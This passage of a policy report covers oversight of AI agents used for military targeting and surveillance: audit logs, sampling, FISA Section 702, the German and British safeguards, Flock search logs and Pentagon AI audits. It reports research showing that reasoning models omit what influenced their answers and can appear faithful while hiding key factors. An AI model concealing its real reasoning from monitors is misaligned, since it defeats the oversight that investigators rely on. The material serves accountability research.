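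Standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published a concept paper in which it asked how organisations identify and audit their agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the goal as tracing each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the permission. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but it is still a draft that nobody is obliged to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the question of what happens to an agent's credentials when the agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it. For surveillance and targeting, the credentials should expire when the session ends, since otherwise the person named in the audit trail may be off duty or have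 left the army by the time the agent acts.

### How many entries to check

Nobody will read most of the entries that thousands of agents produce. A reviewer can still learn a good deal from a random sample. If a share *p* of entries break a rule and she checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1 per cent of a log's entries are violations, a random sample of 299 entries has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one violation. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 entries are enough for a log of 100,000 or 10 million. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours.

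A clean sample of 299 entries suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of all entries are violations, but a log of a million entries could still contain nearly 10,000. To detect violations that occur once in 1,000 entries, the reviewer would need a sample of about 3,000, as in the weapon trials described earlier. The formula also assumes that she recognises every violation she sees. If she misses half, she needs 598 entries instead of 299.

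The reviewer should pick the entries herself, after the unit has given her the root of its Merkle tree. If the unit knew her selection in advance, it could alter those entries before producing the root. The proofs for 299 entries total about 190 kilobytes.

Sampling whole tasks makes more sense for agents than sampling single entries. An agent might make 200 searches that are each within its permissions but together amount to a file on one person's private life. A reviewer who drew one of those searches at random would see nothing wrong.

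Random samples rarely catch isolated abuse. If an officer has an AI agent look up his former wife once, and the log holds a million entries, a random sample of 299 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including that search. Inspectors who audit surveillance queries also need targeted checks, for instance on searches with no case number.

Targeted checks depend on how the software stores its records. In tests on artificial logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked up decisions by automatic safeguards. Every result was relevant when they searched using separate fields, compared with only about one in 77 when they used a plain text search. Someone still has to run the search, so a commander could assign a person to do it and give them time for it. An inspector could then ask when that person last searched the records.

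### Stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), joined the National Security Agency and partners in four allied countries in issuing guidance on AI agents. Under this guidance, according to TechInformed, operators should monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its prompts, tool calls and actions.

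That reasoning may not fully explain a bad recommendation, because a model can leave out what influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

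Later work, however, gives little reason to rely on an agent's written reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model actually uses from reasoning that justifies an answer afterward. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors. In the clinic case, an agent might cite the antenna as the deciding evidence when it had actually relied on the old database entry.

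The evaluation group METR has argued that stated reasoning can be highly informative even when it is not fully faithful. That seems right for finding leads. If an agent writes that it is ignoring a hospital notice because the notice looks fake, an investigator would want to know. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their logs, partly because its form varies between models and suppliers may forbid customers to keep it. An army that uses agents for targeting should probably keep the reasoning, but separately from the record of what the agent read and did.

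Rerunning the agent is a better test of what influenced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes changing the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether the answer changes. An investigator could remove the old database entry and run the clinic agent 20 times, since its output may vary. If the agent recommended the building only when the entry was present, the entry mattered, whatever the agent had written. This test works only if the log preserves the original inputs and settings and the army keeps a working copy of that model version, which the supplier may have replaced months ago.

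### Drones and secret files

A drone has limited storage, but log entries take up very little of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system added 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event. An agent taking ten actions a second would add about 18 megabytes an hour. By comparison, one camera recording at 5 megabits a second, a typical rate for compressed footage, fills 2.25 gigabytes an hour.

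Developers could have a drone save only the seconds around each targeting decision, along with a hash of any longer recording that the control station receives. But if, for example, a family walked into the target building twenty minutes before a strike and the software ignored them, the investigator would want footage that the drone had deleted.

A munition destroys its log when it explodes, so it should transmit its entries before it attacks. If its signal is jammed, it may be able to send only a 32-byte hash of the log. The hash can show that nobody has altered the data if someone later recovers the storage chip. Without the chip, the hash can't reveal what the entries said, and the investigator has to rely on whatever the control station recorded.

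Complete logs are also dangerous to keep. An enemy who obtained a year of target files could learn what the army knew and how it found out, and a year of police search records would identify suspects, many of them innocent. Rousek acknowledges that classification rules may make full logging impractical. One answer is to encrypt each entry with its own key and store the entries apart from the hashes. An auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 then gets only three keys. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues works this way, though they concede that anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

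Separating the entries from the hashes also lets an agency delete personal data it no longer has a right to keep, without breaking the chain. But the agency could also use this to destroy evidence and claim it was protecting privacy. The log should record who ordered each deletion and under what rule, and deletions that concern an open complaint should require an outside inspector's approval.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

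Article 12 of the EU AI Act is one of the few laws that require AI systems to keep logs. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes and monitor the system in use. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as some kinds of policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so police will have to meet a logging standard that armies and intelligence services will not. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents do not automatically count as high-risk.

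Only remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a list of minimum contents. The table compares that list with the minimum fields in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

| Information | Article 12, biometric identification | IETF draft, agents |
|---|---|---|
| System or agent | Not listed | Agent's identifier, but no model version |
| Authorising person | Not listed | Person or system the agent acts for |
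| Instructions | Not listed | Not listed |
| Data consulted | Reference database, and the input data for searches that led to a match | Database or tool accessed, but no date for its data |
| Action and time | Start and end of each use | Action requested, time, and whether the system allowed it |
| Human review | People who verified the result | Not listed |
| Later events | Not listed | Withdrawn permissions and corrective steps |

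Neither list would have been enough to investigate the clinic strike, because neither includes the age of the data or what the operator saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs of inputs and outputs miss failures in delegation and in how people exercise oversight. Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify who should write the records, so a harness that logs only its own account of events might comply. Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. An international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

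For surveillance, the most worrying gap is that the minimum list covers input data only when a search "has led to a match". If an officer searches a crowd for a journalist and the software doesn't find her, the log must show when he used the system and which database it checked, but need not contain her photograph. An inspector could see that a search took place but have no way to learn whom the officer was looking for.

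## Authorising and inspecting AI-assisted surveillance

To guard against misuse, agencies that search for people require somebody to permit a search beforehand and somebody else to inspect a record of it afterwards. Both controls developed when analysts typed in one name at a time.

### One permission and thousands of searches

Suppose a judge lets an agency investigate one man's phone number. An analyst would read through his calls and ask to look at the two or three contacts who seem to matter. An agent could follow every contact. If each person is in touch with 50 others and the lists don't overlap, an agent that goes two steps from the suspect has searched

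$$1 + 50 + 50^2 = 2{,}551$$

people, and a third step brings the total to 127,551. The judge saw evidence about one of them. An inspector who arrives later has a record of every search but no time to read most of it.

Permission for a search can limit how far it may spread from the original target through chains of contacts. The National Security Agency (NSA) worked under such a rule when it collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2014 President Obama cut the limit from three steps to two. If each person had 50 contacts, that would reduce the number of people within reach by 98 per cent.

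### How the FBI may search Section 702 data

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the best-documented test of both controls. It allows surveillance of foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a special court approves the programme as a whole, for up to a year at a time, rather than each target. In 2025 the programme had roughly 350,000 targets, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Agencies also collect Americans' messages to those targets and can then search the collection for an American's name or email address.

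Each search must meet a standard that the court approves. The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material. Congress added to the FBI's rules in April 2024, mostly by turning the bureau's own reforms into law. To search for an American, an FBI employee now goes through these steps:

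1. The employee chooses to include Section 702 data, which the software leaves out by default.
2. The employee writes down the facts that justify the search.
3. An FBI lawyer approves it. Searches for politicians or journalists also need the deputy director's approval.
4. The software records the search term, the date, the employee and the justification.
5. Justice Department lawyers audit the search within 180 days, a duty that Congress set to end by 20 April 2026.

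The "batch job", which runs many searches under one justification, is the closest thing to an agent in this system. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes how a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. One batch job covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another covered people arrested around the protests of summer 2020. Since September 2023, a lawyer has had to approve every batch job, whatever its size.

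An agent would struggle to meet the requirement for specific facts. The suspect's call list gives it 50 numbers but no reason to suspect their owners, yet it could write a plausible justification for each in a few seconds. The FBI's internal auditors have built a training tool that scores a proposed search for legal risk, and its developers were exploring machine learning to help staff word their justifications. This might prevent some careless mistakes, but the written justification is meant to show that a person had a reason before searching, and it is much weaker evidence of that if software supplied the reason.

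### Why the FBI's count fell

The FBI's published count of searches for Americans has dropped sharply, according to the inspector general's review and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| December to November | Search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 |
| 2023–24 | 5,518 |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 |

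Most of the jump in 2021 came from batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers' attempts to break into American infrastructure. The 96 per cent fall came after two changes in mid-2021. Large batch jobs began to need a lawyer's approval, and the software stopped including Section 702 data in searches unless the user asked for it. Before that, some staff had searched Americans' messages without knowing it. The new default setting may therefore have protected more people than any later reform, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the approval rule.

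The next big fall, of 90 per cent, coincided with the 2024 law. FBI and Justice Department staff blamed the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of "FISA jail", as some called the penalties for repeated mistakes. They worried that colleagues were missing real threats. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that neither it nor the FBI has analysed the causes, and none of the people it interviewed who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. ODNI credits technical controls and individual caution. It calls the 2025 increase slight, though the figure was 34 per cent.

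Some searches were never counted. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes an "advanced filter function" that let FBI staff pick a person from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so staff probably didn't get a lawyer's approval or record a reason, and nobody audited the results. Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024, but it stayed in use until early 2025, so the true totals for both years are unknown. The problem may not be over, since The American Prospect cites a *New York Times* report that the court objected to agencies' filtering tools again in March 2026.

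The counting method would also leave out much of an agent's work. The FBI counts each unique search term once, no matter how often anyone uses it. An agent that searched for one woman's email address every hour for a year would run 8,760 searches but add only one to the total. Batch jobs can inflate the total, because a batch of 50 terms counts as 50 even if only one of them relates to an American.

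The audits found few violations. Of 9,089 searches for Americans in the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers judged 127 to have broken the rules. Sixty-eight of those failed the search standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the user forgot to apply a filter or searched too broadly, and 18 because the facts did not sufficiently support the search. The auditors started from searches that staff had labelled as concerning Americans, so they had to look separately for mislabelled ones. In one set of 10,667 searches labelled as foreign, they found 64 that were for Americans.

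Auditors can check every search only because there are so few. If each check took ten minutes, an illustrative figure, 9,089 searches would take about 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year. At the same rate, checking the number of terms the FBI used in 2021 would take 494,000 hours, or about 275 people working for a year. The FBI's audit unit for national security had three employees and three contractors during the review, with the contract due to end in 2026. If AI agents bring the number of searches back to its earlier level, auditors will have to check a sample or use software to check other software. Neither method would have found the filter tool, because its searches were missing from the records they audit.

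### A repealed law that still applies

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, and then to 12 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports. No further extension followed, so the law was repealed automatically that day.

The surveillance still continues under existing court orders. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that these orders stay in force until they expire, along with the rules attached to them and the court's power to supervise. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so it can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

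Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, notes that on 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal.

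The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search data collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as FBI agents investigating tax fraud need none for a suspect's tax returns. The surveillance court has agreed four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The tax example is awkward because investigators of other crimes usually do need a court order to see tax returns. Just Security points to a 2019 appeals court ruling that treated searches for Americans as separate events, after which a lower court found the searches in that case unconstitutional.

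A warrant rule also looks more practical now that the count is low. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, which, according to government statistics, would remove the need for 62 to 98 per cent of warrant applications. On the 2025 count, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. Agents could push the number up again, but a warrant that covers all of an agent's searches on one person would limit the spread from contact to contact. None of these proposals covers foreigners.

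The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, is one of the bodies that might have settled such arguments. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one member, two short of a quorum. A judge found the removals unlawful, but an appeals court let them stand. In 2023 the same three had formed the majority that recommended court approval for searches of Americans' data, while two Republicans dissented. PCLOB still produced a report on Section 702 in 2026, which found that prior approval had helped reduce violations and that FBI auditing had become more thorough. These findings agree with the inspector general's, though the members most likely to argue for warrants were no longer on the board.

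NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, forbids unlawful surveillance, but that helps little where the law has gaps, as Anthropic argued when it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects that the government wants to use AI on sensitive information about potentially millions of Americans, obtained from data brokers and under Section 702 without a warrant.

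### Britain's double lock

British intelligence agencies need two approvals to use their most intrusive powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve that decision. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but the commissioner must rule within three working days, and the warrant lapses if they refuse.

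Britain already requires something like the warrant that American campaigners want. An agency that has intercepted messages in bulk needs a further warrant to pick out the content of a person's messages if that person is known to be in the British Islands, and this warrant also goes through the double lock. The protection depends on where the person is, whereas under the American proposals it would depend on citizenship or residence.

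The two approvals are reliable only if the minister and judge have accurate information. In 2019 it emerged that MI5, the domestic security service, had for years kept intercepted data in systems that broke the legal safeguards on storage and deletion. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the inspectors, concluded that his judges would not have approved the warrants had they known. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully and that the Home Office should have asked more questions. Ministers and judges had repeatedly approved warrants on the basis of incorrect assurances, which inspection eventually corrected.

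Parliament loosened the rules for some data in 2024, partly because the agencies wanted more material for training machine-learning models. A judicial commissioner can now approve a whole category of large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as published records. The agency may then add individual datasets to the category without asking again. This is sensible for a telephone directory, but AI agents are good at combining datasets, and many harmless ones together may reveal far more than the commissioner expected when approving the category.

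The inspectors have begun to work on this problem. The commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, has produced a guide to judging whether a use of AI is proportionate. One of its members, Muffy Calder, wrote an earlier study with Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald, *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023). It recommends considering the results a tool gives and how much a person inspects them, as well as the data that goes in. A judge could ask about these before approving an agent. The questions would be more useful if the agency had to return after a few months with the actual number of people searched.

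### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone furthest in treating analysis as an intrusion in its own right. Police in the state of Hesse used a platform called hessenDATA, built on Palantir's software, to connect records from separate police databases. On 16 February 2023 the court struck down the provision that allowed this, along with a similar one in Hamburg that had not been used.

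The court held that linking records needs its own justification because it can produce new knowledge about a person, who may be a witness or a crime victim and not a suspect. The police had argued, in effect, that they already held the data lawfully. How strong the justification must be depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. The court singled out self-learning systems as a particular risk because officers may be unable to follow how these systems reach a result. A legislature can therefore either restrict the data and methods until the intrusion is fairly mild, or allow powerful analysis only where there are concrete signs of danger to something as important as a person's life.

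The view that a search of lawfully held data raises new questions suits AI agents much better than the opposite view. An agent that combines a parking fine, a witness statement and a friend's address may infer where somebody sleeps, although no official collected that fact.

The ruling changed state laws more than police practice. It struck down Hamburg's provision immediately. Hesse had until the end of September 2023 to amend its own, did so, and kept using Palantir's software. Bavaria also adopted the software, and the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, challenged the state's law in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir before the state had a law allowing the software's use, and its parliament passed one in November 2025. The court set out what such laws must contain, but whether police follow them still depends on inspectors who can see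 what the software did.

### What Flock's logs revealed

People outside the police have carried out the most revealing inspections of police searches. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that photograph passing number plates, and software for searching the images. Police forces can share their cameras, so one officer's search may cover thousands of local networks. The software logs who searched, when, and the reason the officer gave. Each force can also see other agencies' searches of its cameras, and in many states anyone can request these logs as public records.

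In May 2025 the news site 404 Media examined one such log, which researchers had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois. It contained more than 4,000 searches that local police around the country had run for federal agents or for immigration purposes, although the immigration service had no contract with Flock. The same month, a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman. The reason it gave was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said his officers feared for her safety, but records released later showed that they had opened a death investigation over the fetus.

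The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then collected records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

Internal checks missed these searches partly because each force mostly checked its own officers, if it checked any, while the Danville log recorded what thousands of outsiders had done with Danville's cameras. Many of the searches also broke no rule of the force that ran them. A Texas supervisor had no reason to object to an immigration search that Illinois law would forbid. The researchers were asking a different question from the internal checkers, and could answer it because officers had typed in candid reasons for their searches.

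The person in charge of checking may also be the one misusing the system. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his former girlfriend and her new partner with 228 searches, giving reasons such as a missing child. In Milwaukee, prosecutors accused an officer of searching two people's license plates nearly 180 times in about two months and entering "investigation" as the reason. One of the victims discovered the searches on a website that lets people look up their own plates in published logs. The entries would have looked ordinary to an auditor, but the victim knew there was nothing to investigate.

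An audit by the Illinois secretary of state later found that federal border agents had accessed Illinois data, and in August 2025 Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. It began blocking searches that mention immigration or abortion in states that prohibit such searches, and several cities ended their contracts. Flock also introduced a menu of offence types for officers to choose from. The menu makes the logs easier to analyse, but the officer in the Texas case might have chosen "missing person", and nobody outside would have noticed.

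Human officers ran these millions of searches. If agents take over, the typed reasons will probably become more uniform and less honest, since officers can tell an agent which wording passes the filter. The person's own knowledge would still be useful. Intelligence agencies can't publish their logs, but they can let an independent body check them on someone's behalf. Britain has a tribunal that investigates complaints from people who only suspect surveillance. ODNI describes an American equivalent that serves citizens of qualifying foreign countries and can order a remedy.

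### Face recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts the two controls into law for remote biometric identification. The rules for police differ between live cameras and recordings.

| | Live, in public places | From recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in listed serious crimes | A targeted search linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person |
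| Authorisation | A court or independent authority, beforehand | A court or other authority, beforehand or within 48 hours |
| Main exception | In an emergency, police may start and apply within 24 hours | None needed for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts |
| After a refusal | Police must stop and delete the results | Police must stop and delete the linked data |
| In force | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

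Live identification is otherwise prohibited, and a member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. A judge who authorises it approves scanning everyone who walks past, so the Act also requires limits on the place, the period and the people sought, which are much the same limits an AI agent needs.

From December 2027, nobody may act on a match, live or recorded, unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should prevent some wrongful arrests, though, as with strike reviews, it helps less if both people see only the same picture. If national or EU law deems the requirement disproportionate, governments can drop it for police, migration and border control agencies, which are the most likely to arrest or deport somebody because of a match.

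The Act's exemption for military and national security systems depends on how they are used, so an army's face-recognition program falls under the Act if police use it to find a burglar. But an intelligence service can run the same program without a judge's approval or a second person's check, unless national law requires either. Separate surveillance laws in Britain and Germany fill part of that gap. If an agent serves both police and intelligence officers, its log would have to show which of them each search was for.

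### Whether automated searching is less intrusive

Agencies argue that better searching protects privacy. ODNI gives the example of a traveller who shares a name and some travel patterns with a terrorist. A quick search can show that she is somebody else, so officers have no reason to follow her or question her neighbours. Agencies may also search for people to warn them, and the FBI estimates that in 2025 it used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned. An AI agent could protect privacy further by reading thousands of messages and showing an analyst only the three that matter.

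The argument is sound when the alternative is a more thorough investigation of the same person. It fails when the alternative is no search at all, and cheap searching makes that case more common. Suppose an agent screens a million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks. It correctly flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are really plotters is

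$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.01$$

so about 99 of every 100 people it flags are innocent. Analysts would have to look into some 10,000 lives. That is far fewer than a million, but it may be many more than they would have examined by following up leads.

People also disagree about whether a machine reading a message counts as surveillance. If the agent discards the message and no person sees it, the sender suffers little obvious harm. The German court's reasoning suggests that the harm begins when the software draws a conclusion about the sender. Someone who knows that an agent reads everything may also stop writing to a journalist, even if no analyst would open the messages.

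Agencies could support their claim with figures they don't currently publish. For each agent, they could tell an inspector how many people it searched for, how many then had their messages read by a person, and how many the search cleared of an existing suspicion. A high number of people cleared would support the story of the mistaken traveller. If almost everyone the agent searched for had been under no suspicion beforehand, the search itself would have intruded on their privacy.

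## Legislatures and auditors overseeing military AI

Congress was able to write the FBI's search reforms into law in 2024 because the surveillance power they governed was about to expire. It has similar leverage over military AI because the Pentagon needs new funding every year. But to use that leverage well, legislators have to know what the software does, and most of what they know comes from the Pentagon itself or from auditors.

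### What each body can do and see

Congress can require reports, hold hearings and set legal standards, and it can withhold money to help enforce those demands. In the 2026 defence act, Congress held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the department handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. It could likewise withhold some of Maven's funding until the department supplied error rates. Cutting a travel budget is safer, though, and few legislators would risk underfunding a targeting system during a war.

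| Body | Main powers | Access to classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional defence committees | Laws, budgets, open and closed hearings | Wide, but the department may brief only the senior members on its most secret programmes |
| GAO, which audits for Congress | Audits and public recommendations | Cleared staff can see most records, but GAO can't sue for those on certain intelligence activities |
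| The Pentagon's inspector general | Audits and investigations inside the department | Wide, but the defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, and Congress must then hear of it |
| Press and public | Publicity | Whatever the government releases or somebody leaks |

A senator who learned in a closed hearing that a model mistook ambulances for troop carriers couldn't tell voters about it. She could draft an amendment, but colleagues outside the committee would have to take her word that it was needed.

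Auditors often find problems in the paperwork long before anyone examines the software. By early 2025 DoD OIG, the office of the Pentagon's inspector general, had found that the department's AI office, the CDAO, was overdue with its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. Others in the department were therefore unsure what the CDAO was responsible for. Much the same problem caused the army's failure in the clinic example, where nobody had the job of connecting what separate offices knew.

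### GAO's survey of ten projects

In 2024 a Senate committee asked GAO to examine how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, traces the approach to a 2021 memo with six tenets and a 2022 plan that divided them into 64 lines of work.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

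| Answer | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 (the other three didn't know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Said no requirements for the project matched the tenets | 4 |

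At least two components had therefore planned an oversight body but not yet what it would do. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because testing before release can't cover every situation an agent will meet in use. The four projects with no identified risks may have been harmless, or nobody may have checked them for risks.

These are officials' accounts of their own projects, and a survey can't show whether the software works. GAO also cautions that ten projects can't represent the whole department, where officials had counted 378 projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was higher.

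The study also illustrates how slowly audits move compared with the technology they cover. GAO began it in September 2024 and published it 25 months later. GenAI.mil and its agent-building tool both came out after the survey closed. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers date from a time when few people in the department could build an agent.

### Who was supposed to be checking

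The division that promotes Responsible AI across the department was allowed to employ ten people and had filled three of the posts by February. There were 378 known projects, or 126 per employee. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

A working council is supposed to help the armed services and agencies share solutions. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that during those months, four components had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, so it is not required to keep meeting.

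Some obstacles would remain even with more staff and meetings. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, where mistakes are likely to matter most. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. It could fix this with a better contract, but only if it negotiates the terms before buying.

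The CDAO has also become less independent. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is to develop new technology. An official who wants to delay a project over safety may now have to persuade the person responsible for delivering it. The department also redefined Responsible AI in January. GAO notes that the new AI strategy defines it partly as using models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. A project could therefore satisfy that part of the definition by removing a safeguard.

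GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). CDAO officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring, so the agreement may have little effect.

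GAO can't order the department to act, and it asked Congress to consider enforcing some of its older recommendations. One was that the CDAO set a timeline for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and promised to classify the jobs by September 2026, but GAO had received no update as of September 2025. Alissa Czyz, who directed the new study, told NPR that the 2021 tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. Officials who ignore them break no rule, which is one reason some members of Congress want a statute.

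### What the law already requires

So far, American law on military AI mostly requires the Pentagon to report to Congress. The defence secretary must report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The 2025 defence act also requires him to report regularly until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires notice to Congress when the department waives senior review of an autonomous weapon.

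The waiver notice closes a gap, because the directive itself sets few limits on waivers. A committee that receives a notice can ask what was urgent and when the normal review will follow. But Congress can't veto a waiver, and it is notified only about weapons that would otherwise need review. If officials classify a drone as semi-autonomous, or decide that an agent that ranks buildings isn't a weapon, they don't need a waiver, so Congress gets no notice.

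The 2026 act also created two bodies inside the department. A team from several offices must design a common framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing, security and ethical use. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department is supposed to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A steering committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, must study more advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

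A common framework would help, since GAO found earlier that buyers struggle to decide how to test AI. The timetable is harder to defend, because Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release and the department could replace its main models several times before the framework exists.

### The Senate and House proposals for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June. It approved its version of the 2027 defence act by 18 votes to 9, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee would require of the systems it covers:

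- Human operators can supervise the system and can intervene or stop it.
- A fail-safe lets people take manual control.
- Controllers receive enough data to monitor what it is doing.
- The department keeps records of target-selection data and logic.

The text would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Gillibrand's separate bill would ban.

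Most of this came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The compromise endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, though the wording is less specific than in the other Democratic bills.

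The committee's rules may cover more than Directive 3000.09 does. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the committee's summary mentions a review process for "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. That process could cover the agent that ranks buildings, which currently gets no senior review.

The duty to record "logic" is vague, however, and officials might satisfy it by saving only an agent's written reasoning, which is unreliable evidence of what influenced the agent. The duty to allow intervention doesn't specify how much time an operator must have.

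The House committee's version instead told the Pentagon to update its own policies on AI and autonomous weapons. That would let the department decide more of the content, though it was already late with the update President Trump had ordered.

### The December text

On 8 December, the two chambers each released a version of the FY2027 NDAA, with some differences still unsettled, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) calls the House committee's version final, but it had not yet become law.

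The House release, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains several narrower measures on autonomy and testing in its first two titles:

| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 113 | Standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones |
| 212 | The operational test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports |
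| 217 | A test repository and regional test hubs |
| 218 | An alternative route for testing certain weapons programmes |
| 226 | Autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships |
| 234 | A trial of automated data security for AI systems |

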